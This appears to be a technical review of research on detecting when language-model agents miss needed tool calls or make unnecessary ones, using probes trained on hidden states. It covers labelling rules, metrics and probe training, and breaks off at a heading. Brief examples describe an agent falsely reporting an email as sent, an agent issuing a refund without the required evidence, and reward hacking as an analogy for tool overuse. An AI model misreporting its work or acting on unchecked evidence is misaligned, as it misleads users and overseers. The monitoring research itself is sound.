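# Detecting missed and unnecessary tool calls from a language model's internal states

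## What missed and unnecessary tool calls are, and what a detector reads

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in repeated steps. At each step, the model either answers directly or uses a tool, which is a piece of outside software such as a search engine, a calculator or a company database. The model's structured request to run a tool is a tool call. The model misses a call when it answers directly at a step that required a tool, and makes an unnecessary call when it uses a tool at a step that didn't require one. Several research groups, most of them publishing in 2026, have tried to detect both errors by training small classifiers on the numbers a model computes before any call runs. Most of this work uses open-weight models, because recording those numbers requires a copy of the model.

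### How a tool call works

A language model requests tool calls but does not run them itself. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains that the application lists the available operations, the model writes a request for one of them, and either the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry it out. OpenAI's *Function calling* illustrates the same process with a question about the weather in Paris. The application sends the model the question and a description of a tool named get_weather, which takes a location. The model returns a request that names get_weather and gives Paris as the location. The application runs the code and gets a result, such as 25 degrees. It then sends the model the tool description, question, request, and result, and the model either writes its answer or makes another call.

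A response can contain no tool calls, one, or several. A decision point is the moment when the model either calls a tool or answers directly, and a long agent run has many of them.

### Four outcomes, two of them errors

Crossing what the step required with what the model did gives four cases.

| | The model calls a tool | The model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| **The step requires a tool** (the live price of a share) | Correct call: it looks the price up | Missed call: it gives a price from its training data |
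| **The step requires no tool** (12 + 7) | Unnecessary call: it sends the sum to a calculator | Correct direct answer: it writes 19 |

Most real questions are less clear-cut than these, so sorting them into rows requires a labelling rule. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) counted a problem as requiring a tool if the model failed it at least once in ten attempts without one. They gave four small open-weight models a calculator and 4,000 arithmetic problems. Qwen3-8B missed 140 calls and made 1,526 unnecessary ones, while Llama-3.2-3B missed 1,559 and made 600 unnecessary ones.

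The error rate depends on which problems are included. Qwen3-8B's 140 missed calls are 3.5% of all the problems, but about 24% of the 578 problems that required a tool for that model.

A missed call usually leads to a wrong answer, written as confidently as a right one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, measured how often six models succeed without tools. The average was 69.4% on easy tasks and 15.5% on hard ones, such as trillion-scale arithmetic or questions about invented entities, so a model that skips the tool on hard tasks will usually be wrong. A missed call can also leave an action undone. If the model skips a compliance check before a trade, the trade goes ahead unchecked. If it skips the tool that sends an email, it can still write that the email was sent.

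Unnecessary calls mostly waste time and money. Every call adds at least one round trip, and the tool may charge a fee. OpenAI also bills tool descriptions as input tokens, and the follow-up request in its weather example sends them again, so an unnecessary call costs money even when the tool is free, though prompt caching reduces this cost. Unnecessary calls are more serious when the tool changes things in the world, because a refund or share order may be impossible to undo. The right balance between missed and unnecessary calls therefore depends on the tool, and no single detector setting will suit both a calculator and a payment system.

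### Wrong tool, wrong arguments

Missed and unnecessary tool calls are both errors in deciding whether to call a tool. A model can also call a tool when it should but choose the wrong one, or choose the right one but give it a wrong argument, such as an incorrect date. Most work on tool-calling errors covers these other failures, and its results don't necessarily apply to missed and unnecessary calls.

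*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark, into seven categories: correct calls, unparseable output, wrong argument types, invented tool or parameter names, missing parameters, wrong argument values, and unnecessary calls. Only the last category concerns whether a call was needed. The categories leave out missed calls, which the method could hardly detect because it reads the model's state at the final token of the finished call, and there is no such token when the model makes no call.

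Ordinary code can catch some of the other categories. A validator can reject an unknown tool name or a word where a number belongs, and OpenAI's strict mode keeps calls to the declared format. These methods don't determine whether a call is needed, so a well-formed but unnecessary request to add 12 and 7 passes every check.

In practice, a model that usually picks the right tool can still miss many necessary calls. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, replayed multi-step agent runs with the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B. When the model called a tool, it named the right one 90.8% of the time, but it made no call on 34.2% of the steps that required one.

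### Why logs are a weak detector

An agent's log records each tool call, its arguments and its result, but not whether the question required a call. This makes missed calls hard to identify from the log. If one agent answers 12 + 7 directly and another invents a share price, both logs show a reply with no call. Unnecessary calls are a little easier to identify because each one has an entry, but the entry looks like a success. If an agent uses a calculator for 12 + 7, the log shows that the calculator ran and returned 19.

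The other complaint, stressed by Tatsat and Shater of the bank Barclays, is that logs arrive after the model has acted, when an early mistake may already have altered every later step. This is true, but it slightly overstates the case for looking inside the model. When the developer's own code runs the tools, that code receives each request before anything happens, so a careful application can hold a dubious call for review without access to the model's internals. (With tools that run on Anthropic's servers, execution is normally complete by the time the developer sees the request.) The application cannot intercept a call that the model never made, so an internal signal would add the most in detecting missed calls.

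### Tokens, layers, hidden states and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes it through a series of layers that each add something to it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into a score for every possible next token. The last token of the prompt is a natural place to look for tool need because its hidden states exist before the model has written anything and directly affect whether the reply opens with a tool call.

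A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. The usual kind is linear:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights, one for each entry of $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the weighted sum plus the constant is 1.1, the probe outputs 0.75. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the output is high on examples with one label and low on examples with the other, while the language model stays fixed. The weights $w$ also define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe in effect measures how far a hidden state lies along that direction.

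What a probe detects depends on the labels it is trained on. A need probe is trained on whether the step required a tool, and an action probe is trained in the same way on whether the model went on to call one. A detector for missed calls needs both pieces of information, because it should flag a step when the need probe gives a high score and the model is about to answer directly. A low need score when the model is about to call a tool suggests an unnecessary call.

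A direction made of thousands of weights is hard for a human reviewer to interpret. Tatsat and Shater therefore put a sparse autoencoder between the model and the probe. This separate network, trained beforehand, converts a hidden state into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. They cite feature numbers above 100,000 for a single layer. A person or another language model can look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "numbers and numerical data". The probe then weighs these features instead of the hidden state's raw values, so whoever receives a warning can see which features triggered it.

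### Scoring a detector

Tatsat and Shater tested one such need probe on 1,993 decision points from GPT-OSS 20B that they had kept out of its training.

| | Probe output: no tool required | Probe output: tool required |
|---|---|---|
| **Label: no tool required** | 741 | 225 |
| **Label: tool required** | 267 | 760 |

This confusion matrix is easy to mistake for the earlier table of four outcomes. The 267 are steps where the probe failed to detect that a tool was needed, whether or not the agent called one.

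Recall is the share of tool-requiring steps that the probe catches, here 760 of 1,027, or 74%. Precision is the share of its "tool required" outputs that are correct, here 760 of 985, or 77%. Accuracy over the whole table is 75.3%, compared with 51.5% for answering "tool required" every time.

Precision depends heavily on how often steps require a tool. In this test, about half did. If the same probe were used on an agent that needed a tool at only one step in twenty, with the same recall and false-alarm rate (225 of 966, or 23%), precision would fall to about 14%, so roughly six in seven alerts would be false.

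Accuracy misleads in a different way when one class is rare. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, only 578 of 4,000 problems required the calculator, so a rule of never calling would be right 85.5% of the time without detecting a single need. For this reason Cheng and colleagues report the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. To compute it, multiply the two correct cells of the confusion matrix, subtract the product of the two wrong cells, and divide by the square root of the product of all four row and column totals. For the need probe above:

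$$\text{MCC} = \frac{741 \cdot 760 - 225 \cdot 267}{\sqrt{966 \cdot 1027 \cdot 1008 \cdot 985}} \approx 0.51$$

The score runs from -1 to 1, and a rule that always gives the same answer gets 0 by convention. The probe's 0.51 is just inside the range that Cheng and colleagues call good to strong.

All of these measures require a threshold, the score above which the detector reports a need. AUROC doesn't require one. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three steps that require a tool score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two that do not score 0.5 and 0.2. The positive case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Halving every score leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but a detector with its threshold at 0.5 no longer raises any alerts.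 A high AUROC means that a good threshold may exist, but someone still has to find it and may have to find it again for the next set of tasks.

### A readable signal need not be a used one

A probe that scores well shows that a weighted sum can extract information about tool need from the hidden state. It doesn't show whether the model's behaviour depends on that information, and the terms used in the literature tend to blur this distinction. Sun and colleagues found that probes could read tool need in six models with AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96, although the same models called tools freely on easy tasks. They conclude that the models "already know" when to call, which is a stronger claim than the probe result alone supports.

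Arithmetic problems with long numbers, for example, tend to require a calculator, and a model has to represent the numbers to process the question. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the numbers' length, even if the model contains nothing like an estimate of its own ability. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found the need for a tool easier to read in arithmetic, where difficulty is visible in the question, than in factual questions, where it mostly is not. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, found the same problem in predicting which tool a request calls for. The tool could be identified about as well from a separate text encoder given only the request as from the model's hidden states, so the tool label read from those states might reflect only the request's topic.

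To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Wu and colleagues added a vector to the hidden state to push the model from one tool towards another, a technique known as steering. Across eight models, the call switched to the chosen tool in 56–78% of tool pairs, while random vectors of the same length switched at most 3 pairs in 210. This is good evidence that the vector affects which tool the model calls, but it doesn't show whether the vector affects the decision to call a tool at all. Tatsat and Shater set the most important sparse features to zero and ran the probe again, which changed the probe's output in some cases. As they point out, this shows which features the probe depends on, and a separate experiment would be needed to test the model's own decision.

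A probe that only has to flag errors can use a signal that the model doesn't act on. If the model always acted on the signal in its hidden states for whether a tool is needed, the predictions of a probe reading that signal would match every action the model took, including the mistaken ones, and the probe would never flag an error.

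## Deciding whether a tool call was needed

A need probe is trained on steps labelled by whether a tool call was needed, so researchers must first choose a labelling rule. Some rules copy what another agent did at the same step, some use a person's or a model's rating of whether the question needs a tool, and some check whether the probed model answers correctly without tools. The same direct answer can therefore count as a missed call under one rule and as correct behaviour under another.

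### Copying a recorded run

The easiest labels to obtain come from a recording of another agent doing the same task. If that agent's next action was a tool call, the step counts as requiring a tool, and otherwise it doesn't. Tatsat and Shater labelled their decision points this way, using Nemotron, a dataset of recorded agent runs. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard also supplies reference calls, which graders compare with the model's own.

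This rule works on long runs, and it covers actions as well as questions. If the recorded agent ran a compliance check before a trade, that step requires a check, however confident the model being tested is. But the labels also reflect the recorded agent's habits. If the agent used a calculator for 12 + 7, a model that writes 19 without one is counted as missing a call. So is a model that makes the same call one step later, after asking the user a sensible question. The 34.2% of required calls that GPT-OSS 20B missed in Tatsat and Shater's test therefore measures how often the model departed from the recording, and some of those departures may have been harmless.

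Yeats and colleagues were able to count unnecessary calls on the Berkeley leaderboard, so Sun and colleagues slightly overstate their objection that it and similar benchmarks assume every task requires a tool. Still, a reference call doesn't show whether a particular model could have done the task without a tool. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) split the leaderboard's multi-step search questions into 314 single ones and checked which of them each model answered correctly without searching, which gave every model its own set of labels.

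### Judging the question

In the public benchmarks MetaTool and When2Call, a person or a strong language model judges from the question whether it requires a tool. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) reproduces a MetaTool prompt that lists four reasons for using a tool: the task involves live or external data, has specialised inputs or outputs, is in a domain beyond the model's abilities, or needs personalisation. The prompt instructs the model to decide based on its own capabilities, but the benchmark has one correct answer per question, regardless of the model being tested.

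Differences in ability between models hardly matter for the prompt's example question, "Are there any loopholes that hackers can exploit on my website?", because no model can inspect the site without a tool. They matter a lot for 867 × 671, which some models can calculate reliably and others can't. Cheng and colleagues make the same complaint about SMART, a dataset and training method for reducing tool overuse. In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues define overuse as relying on tools for tasks that the model could solve from its own knowledge, so what counts as overuse depends on the model. But according to Cheng and colleagues, SMART's labels are the same for every model.

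Cheng and colleagues found that four models predicted poorly whether they needed a tool. They asked each model for a yes or no before it answered, and compared the replies with labels based on the model's actual performance. On arithmetic, the MCC was between 0.07 and 0.23. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions that tempt models into repeating common falsehoods, it ranged from -0.04 to 0.19, except for Llama-3.1-8B, which said "no" to every question and so had no defined score. The extra question also changed whether the model went on to call a tool on 18% to 49% of the problems, so a benchmark that asks first doesn't measure the model's ordinary behaviour.

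### Making the model answer without tools

Sun and colleagues have the model answer each task once without tools. They label the task as requiring a tool for that model if the answer is wrong, and as not requiring one otherwise.

The When2Tool benchmark includes both tasks that need a tool call and tasks that don't. It has 18 environments, each with its own tools and type of task. In 15 of them, most tasks can be solved with one call. Tasks in the other three have three steps, and the result of each step is the input to the next. The environments are divided evenly among three kinds of need for a tool, and each has three difficulty levels.

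| Kind of need | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation: are the numbers too large? | 20 + 20 | (810 × 87) − 85 + 178 | Arithmetic with trillions, 5 × 5 determinants |
| Knowledge: did the model learn the fact? | The year of the first Moon landing | The year of the Treaty of Tordesillas | The year of an invented treaty |
| Execution: are there too many steps to track? | The output of a one-line program | The output of a short loop | The output of a program with 20 or more iterations |

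The invented facts in the hard knowledge tasks guarantee that no model has read the answer. Every answer is a number, a string or a list that a program can check, so no language model has to do the grading. With 20 training and 50 test tasks per level in each environment, the benchmark has 1,080 training tasks and 2,700 test tasks. Without tools, the six models had the following accuracy on the test tasks:

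| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0% | 25.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 61.2% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.9% | 58.1% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8% | 69.1% | 21.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% | 48.9% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.7% | 63.7% | 20.6% |
| Average | 69.4% | 54.4% | 15.5% |

The difficulty levels work as intended on average, but they are a poor substitute for labels based on a model's measured failures. Qwen3-1.7B gets 63% of the easy tasks wrong, so it needs a tool for most of them, while Qwen3-32B solves more than two thirds of the medium tasks without one. Sun and colleagues trained one probe on measured failures and another on easy versus hard tasks, then used each to decide when Qwen3-4B should call a tool. The first probe gave 84.8% accuracy at about 0.46 calls per task, and the second gave 82.2% with slightly more calls. This is weak evidence,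 because the first probe also had 900 training examples while the second had 600, and only the first had seen medium tasks.

One forced answer without a tool is weak evidence of whether the model needs one. Some of the hard tasks are yes-or-no questions, such as whether 104,729 is prime. A model that guesses will be right half the time, and the task will then be labeled "no tool required".

### One attempt or ten

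Cheng and colleagues are much stricter and count a problem as needing a tool if the model fails even one of ten attempts without tools. They run the attempts at temperature 0.7, which makes the model choose its words partly at random, so the ten answers can differ.

If a model answers a problem correctly with probability $p$ on each attempt, it gets all ten attempts right with probability $p^{10}$. When $p = 0.9$, this is about 0.35, so a rule that requires ten correct attempts will usually label the problem "tool required", while a rule that tests only one attempt usually won't.

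| Accuracy on the problem | Chance of "tool required", one attempt | Chance of "tool required", ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 20% | 89% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% |
| 95% | 5% | 40% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% |

Each rule gives noisy labels near the accuracy at which the two labels are equally likely, which is 50% for the one-attempt rule and about 93% for the ten-attempt rule. If Cheng and colleagues repeated their procedure on problems that a model solves 90% of the time, about 45% of the labels would change. No probe can predict this variation, because it is due to chance.

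The choice of ten attempts is also arbitrary. With enough attempts, any problem the model sometimes gets wrong will count as requiring a tool. Cheng and colleagues varied the number of attempts and found that, averaged over the four models, the share of arithmetic problems requiring a tool was 26.2% with five attempts, 32.0% with ten and 34.7% with fifteen. On TruthfulQA, the shares were 22.5%, 28.2% and 31.4%. Changing the temperature between 0.5 and 0.9 had less effect, moving the arithmetic average from 29.9% to 33.3% and the TruthfulQA average by less than half a percentage point.

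Cheng and colleagues also used different sampling settings in the two stages. The ten attempts used random sampling, but when the models had tools and their behavior was recorded, each model always took its most likely next token. A model might answer a problem correctly every time under the second setting, yet fail one of ten attempts at temperature 0.7. It would then count as missing a call on a problem it always gets right in practice.

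Which rule is better depends on how serious a wrong answer would be. A model that answers a trivia question correctly 90% of the time may not need to search, but the ten-attempt rule will often label the search as necessary. A 10% error rate is far too high for a payment calculation, yet the one-attempt rule will label most such problems as safe to answer without a tool.

### How often models disagree with the labels

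Cheng and colleagues then gave each model a calculator for the arithmetic problems and a search tool for TruthfulQA, and used the ten-attempt labels to sort every problem into one of the four outcomes. Each figure is a percentage of the problems in its task.

| Task and model | Correct calls | Missed calls | Unnecessary calls | Correct direct answers | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic** | | | | | |
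| Qwen3-8B | 11.0 | 3.5 | 38.2 | 47.4 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.3 | 14.5 | 12.0 | 67.1 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5 | 30.1 | 8.4 | 51.1 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2 | 39.0 | 15.0 | 32.9 | 54.0 |
| **TruthfulQA** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4 | 17.9 | 13.2 | 60.5 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 18.7 | 23.1 | 45.5 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 15.9 | 14.9 | 57.2 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.1 | 20.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 32.8 |

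On arithmetic, the total mismatch ranges from 26.5% for Qwen3-4B to 54.0% for Llama-3.2-3B. The range on TruthfulQA is narrower, from 30.8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 41.8% for Qwen3-4B. The kind of error changes with both model and task. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B makes unnecessary calls about eleven times as often as it misses one, while the other three models' errors are mostly missed calls. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B misses more calls than it makes unnecessarily, and only Qwen3-4B shows the opposite pattern. Cheng and colleagues reasonably conclude that no single bias towards or against tools explains the errors.

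Measuring each error as a share of all problems can obscure which one the model is more prone to, though. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B makes more unnecessary calls than missed ones, but it fails to search on 60% of the questions that required a search and searches on only 34% of those that didn't.

The mismatch figures can also be compared with a constant rule of never calling a tool. That rule's mismatch rate would equal the share of problems that required a tool, which is the sum of the first two columns. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, this is 14.5%, compared with the model's actual 41.7%. In seven of the eight rows, never calling would have matched the labels better than the model did. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, which beats the constant rule by 2 points. These results don't justify removing the tools, since a missed call on a hard multiplication usually matters more than an unnecessary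 call to a calculator. But a lower mismatch rate doesn't necessarily mean a better agent, and a detector can look useful on this measure just by discouraging calls.

### The argument for calling only when necessary

Labels based on forced answers rest on the assumption that a tool is meant to supply what the model can't work out alone. In *Position*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) turn this assumption into a norm. They say an agent should call an external tool only when doing so is "epistemically necessary", meaning that the agent can't complete the task reliably by reasoning over what it already has. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) adopts the same criterion and calls the two ways of breaking it "tool bypass" and "over-delegation", which correspond to missed and unnecessary calls.

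The argument starts from the set of tasks that a given model can do reliably by itself. This set differs between models, so no single policy on tool use can suit all of them. A label that ignores the model is safe only at the extremes, for tasks that every model can do alone or that none can. An agent can't see the edge of its own set, so it has to estimate the probability $p$ of finishing the task without outside help, given everything in its context so far. It then applies a threshold $\alpha$:

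$$\text{reason alone if } p \ge \alpha, \qquad \text{call a tool if } p < \alpha$$

Wang and colleagues don't set a value for $\alpha$, because it depends on how much risk the agent's users will accept. The one-attempt and ten-attempt rules amount to noisy versions of this test with $\alpha$ at 0.5 and about 0.93.

Because $p$ depends on the context, it changes during a run. Once a search has returned the right page, a second search for the same fact is unnecessary. The forced-answer studies give each task a single label, which can't reflect this change. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only single questions and not long agent runs.

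Unnecessary calls waste time and money, but a more distinctive problem is that they can stop an agent from improving its own reasoning. If developers reward an agent only for correct final answers, a reliable tool is the safest way to earn the reward, so the agent will learn to use it even for problems it could have solved alone. Because it never tries to reason through those problems, training can't reinforce that reasoning, and its own ability stops improving. Wang and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

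This argument is plausible, but they report no experiment to support it. It also gives no reason to avoid redundant calls after training, since a deployed model with fixed weights learns nothing from solving a problem itself. And some developers may be happy for a model to stay bad at long multiplication as long as it has a calculator.

Wang and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that each task requires a fixed amount of "epistemic effort", which tools can move outside the model but can't reduce. They formally define this amount as the minimum over all successful strategies, so by definition no successful strategy can use less. But that doesn't mean every successful strategy uses the same amount, and a calculator call is surely less work than a page of long multiplication.

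They limit their claim, saying the norm fits best where the goal is efficient reasoning and growing ability rather than optimal control or speed. The bigger problem for labelling is that the threshold test includes the model's chance of success but not the tool's. It also omits rules that the agent must follow regardless of what it knows.

### Unreliable tools, redundant calls and required checks

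These omissions matter in three kinds of case, where the labelling rules produce different labels. The last row of the table adds what Wu, Lee and colleagues call utility, the model's score with the tool minus its score without it.

| Labelling rule | The tool is wrong more often than the model | The model already knows what the call would return | Policy requires a check that the model could skip and still be right |
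|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded run | Required if the recorded agent called | Required if the recorded agent called | Required if the recorded agent complied |
| Judgement of the question | Depends on whether the judge knows about the tool | Depends on what the judge thinks the model knows | Required if the judge saw the policy |
| One attempt without tools | Required if the attempt fails | Not required | Not required |
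| Ten attempts without tools | Required if any attempt fails | Not required | Not required |
| Score with the tool minus score without | Calling does harm | Calling gains nothing | Calling gains nothing |

Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 70% of the time without search, but only 60% of the time with it, because the search results are full of outdated pages. Without search, the model will almost certainly fail at least one of ten attempts, so the ten-attempt rule labels the search "required", and following that label makes the agent less accurate.

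Wu, Lee and colleagues tested real searches and found that searching did most of its harm when the model needed no help. They had GPT-OSS-120B describe 500 entities from real chat logs, once without searching and once with a compulsory Google search, and a language model scored the facts in each answer. They sorted the scores into low, middle and high bands and counted anything below high as needing help. Of the 350 descriptions that needed help, 44% moved up a band with the search, about 54% stayed in the same band and only 8 descriptions moved down. Of the 150 that were already good, 32% moved down. The bands are wide (the middle one runs from 0.1 to 0.9), so some descriptions that stayed in the same band may also have improved. Even so, a developer can't tell whether a call will help from a label based only on failure without tools.

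The same study included GPT-5.5, a proprietary OpenAI model, which averaged 0.85 on this task without searching and 0.86 when it always searched. Choosing the better of the two results for each question in hindsight would have raised the average to 0.94, so searching helped on a good number of questions and hurt on others. Some of this increase is due to chance, because GPT-5.5 ran with random sampling, and picking the better of two varying answers raises the average even when the tool has no effect.

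A tool's utility can't exceed the model's room for improvement, so no tool can help a model that already scores 1. But need is much easier to measure than utility, because it only requires running the model alone and checking whether it fails. Measuring utility also requires running the tool, and the result may change with the search provider. When2Tool avoids this problem by simulating tools that always return the same correct response. This keeps the labels consistent, but gives a detector no training examples in which a tool returns a bad response.

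Whether a harmless redundant call matters depends on its price. The remaining 102 of the 150 good descriptions stayed good after the search, so the bands showed no improvement from those searches. If the tool is a free local calculator, few people will mind. If each search costs money and the agent is limited to a fixed number, Wu, Lee and colleagues would use them on the questions with the largest gains. A useful call can then be the wrong one to make because another would gain more. A model that is right 95% of the time may also have good reason to check its answer before something expensive depends on it.

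The forced-answer rules fail most plainly on required checks. In an example from *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge, C2. The agent must establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund and that the amount is right. Instead, the agent looks up a different charge, C1, finds matching values, and refunds C2. The refund may be allowed and may go through, but the agent never had the evidence for it. Skipping the lookup of C2 was therefore an error under the paper's criterion, even though judging by the outcome alone would make the lookup seem unnecessary.

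*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) similarly treats skipping a mandatory tool as a likely error. Its instructions to a language model that grades agents apply this to an agent that opens a file with ordinary code when a designated file tool exists, even if the code works. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) argues more generally that an agent should judge whether its evidence is adequate before it answers or acts. It gives the example of an agent that sees only one face of a Rubik's cube at a time and can't find the next move by reasoning more about that face.

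A forced-answer test doesn't work for tool calls that change something in the world, such as sending an email. A model without an email tool fails every attempt to send one, so the label is always "tool required", even when the user only wanted a draft. Wang and colleagues' wording doesn't fit these calls consistently either. Their definition covers sending an email because it is based on completing the task, but elsewhere they justify a call only by uncertainty that reasoning can't resolve, and an agent that knows exactly what to send has no such uncertainty. For these calls, the label has to come from the user's request and the organisation's rules. When a rule applies every time, such as looking up a charge before refunding it, the application can enforce it without a probe by blocking the refund until the lookup has run.

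## Training a probe to predict tool need

Once the tasks are labeled, training a need probe takes seconds on an ordinary processor. Sun and colleagues give the fullest account of the method. They trained a probe for each of six open-weight models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and all six predicted the labels of new tasks well. It is less clear that the probes detect tool need itself, because a probe that detected question difficulty or task type could get similar scores.

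### From labelled tasks to a score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect labelled tasks. Sun and colleagues used the 900 single-step training tasks in their When2Tool benchmark. If a model failed a task without tools, its label $y$ was 1, meaning "tool required", and otherwise it was 0.
2. Run the model over each prompt once. Every model makes this forward pass anyway before it starts a reply.
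3. Take the hidden state of the prompt's last token at every layer, and join these vectors into one long vector $h$. For Qwen3-4B, 37 vectors of 2,560 numbers each make a vector of 94,720 numbers.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts $y$ from $h$.
5. Test the result on new tasks. Sun and colleagues used 2,250, from the same 15 environments as the training tasks.

The probe's output is $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. Suppose that $h$ had only three entries, (0.8, -1.2, 0.5), and that training had produced the weights (1.5, -0.5, -0.4) and the constant -0.3. Then:

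$$w \cdot h + b = 1.2 + 0.6 - 0.2 - 0.3 = 1.3, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.3}} \approx 0.79$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would report that this task requires a tool.

Fitting the regression means finding the weights and constant that minimise

$$-\sum_i \left[ y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \right] + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum penalises confident mistakes. The task above would add 0.24 to the sum if its label were 1, and 1.54 if its label were 0. The last term penalises large weights, which is why the regression is called "regularised". Without this term, a probe with 94,720 weights and 900 training examples could fit the training labels perfectly by using accidental patterns, and then do worse on new tasks.

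Sun and colleagues rescaled the entries of $h$ to be comparable in size, then set $\lambda$ to 10,000. They compared values of $\lambda$ on the test tasks, so picking the best one from that comparison would overstate the probe's performance. The overstatement would be small, though, because AUROC changes by at most about 0.02 for any model as $\lambda$ goes from 10 to 10,000.

They also divide the weighted sum by a "temperature", normally 2, before converting it to a probability. In the example, this would lower $p$ from 0.79 to 0.66. This doesn't affect AUROC, but it changes how many tasks pass any threshold other than 0.5.

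### How well the probe predicts need

| Model | AUROC, all tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.864 | 0.831 | 0.904 | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.906 | 0.948 | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.941 | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 0.951 | 0.903 | 0.939 | 88.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.892 | 0.867 | 0.884 | 84.9% |
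| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.906 | 0.849 | 0.956 | 87.2% |

The accuracy figures need a constant rule beside them. Qwen3-1.7B fails about 77% of the benchmark's test tasks without tools, so always answering "tool required" would be right about 77% of the time, and the probe improves on this by only 8 points or so. For the other five models, the better constant rule would be right 50% to 58% of the time, so the probes' 85% to 89% is a much larger gain. (These constant-rule figures are approximate because they include the benchmark's 450 multi-step tasks, which the probes' accuracy figures leave out.)

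AUROC is lowest on medium tasks for every model, probably in part because single-attempt labels are noisiest for tasks that a model solves only sometimes.

For the multi-step tasks, they trained separate probes on 180 examples. AUROC ranged from 0.80 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.97 for Qwen3-4B. They suggest that Llama-3.3-70B scored lowest because it makes too few tool calls on these tasks, which makes the labels noisier. But if the labels come from runs without tools, as they do elsewhere in the benchmark, how often the model calls tools can't affect them. Another possibility is that 180 examples are too few for this model's probe, which has 663,552 weights, the most of the six.

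Wu, Lee and colleagues found support for the main result with a different design. In place of a linear probe, they used a small neural network that reads the last token's hidden state from a prompt that doesn't offer the tool. Across six open-weight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters, it generally predicted need more accurately than the models did when asked whether they needed help. The same method didn't reliably predict the tool's utility, which also depends on what the tool returns.

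### Which layers and tokens to read

Joining all the layers gives the best results, but one layer is enough for a usable probe.

| Model | All layers | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 0.916 | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 0.921 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.894 | 0.880 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.908 |

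Probes trained on all layers together scored 0.024 to 0.033 higher than those trained on the better single layer. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that information about tool need is spread across the network. However, they tried only two single layers per model, and another layer might close some of the gap.

Cheng and colleagues searched more widely, training a separate probe at every layer for each of the last 20 tokens of the question and testing it on 30% of the problems. On arithmetic, probes in a broad band of middle and late layers exceeded an MCC of 0.4 for most models. On TruthfulQA, the region above 0.4 was much smaller. A 32-layer model requires 640 probes, and the best of them will look good partly by luck, especially on TruthfulQA, which has only about 245 test questions. The width of the region above 0.4 is therefore better evidence than the highest score.

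The last token is a sensible default because its hidden state is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. An earlier token's state can only contain information from that token and the ones before it. In "Compute exactly: 20 + 20", for example, the state for "Compute" can't reflect how hard the sum is. An average over the whole prompt would include many such states. It might still give steadier scores on long conversations, where the reason for needing a tool can appear far from the end, but Sun and colleagues didn't test averaging.

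The last token's hidden state also reflects which tools are available. Wu, Wang and colleagues took example requests for 15 tools, deleted the requested tool from the list, and looked at cases where the model then named a different one. They tried to predict that choice separately from the hidden state before the deletion and the one after it. At the last layer, exactly one of the two states gave the right prediction in 21 cases, and in 18 of those it was the state after the deletion. They studied which tool a model picks, but a need probe reads the same hidden state, so its scores may also shift when a developer adds or removes a tool.

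### Reading before or after the call

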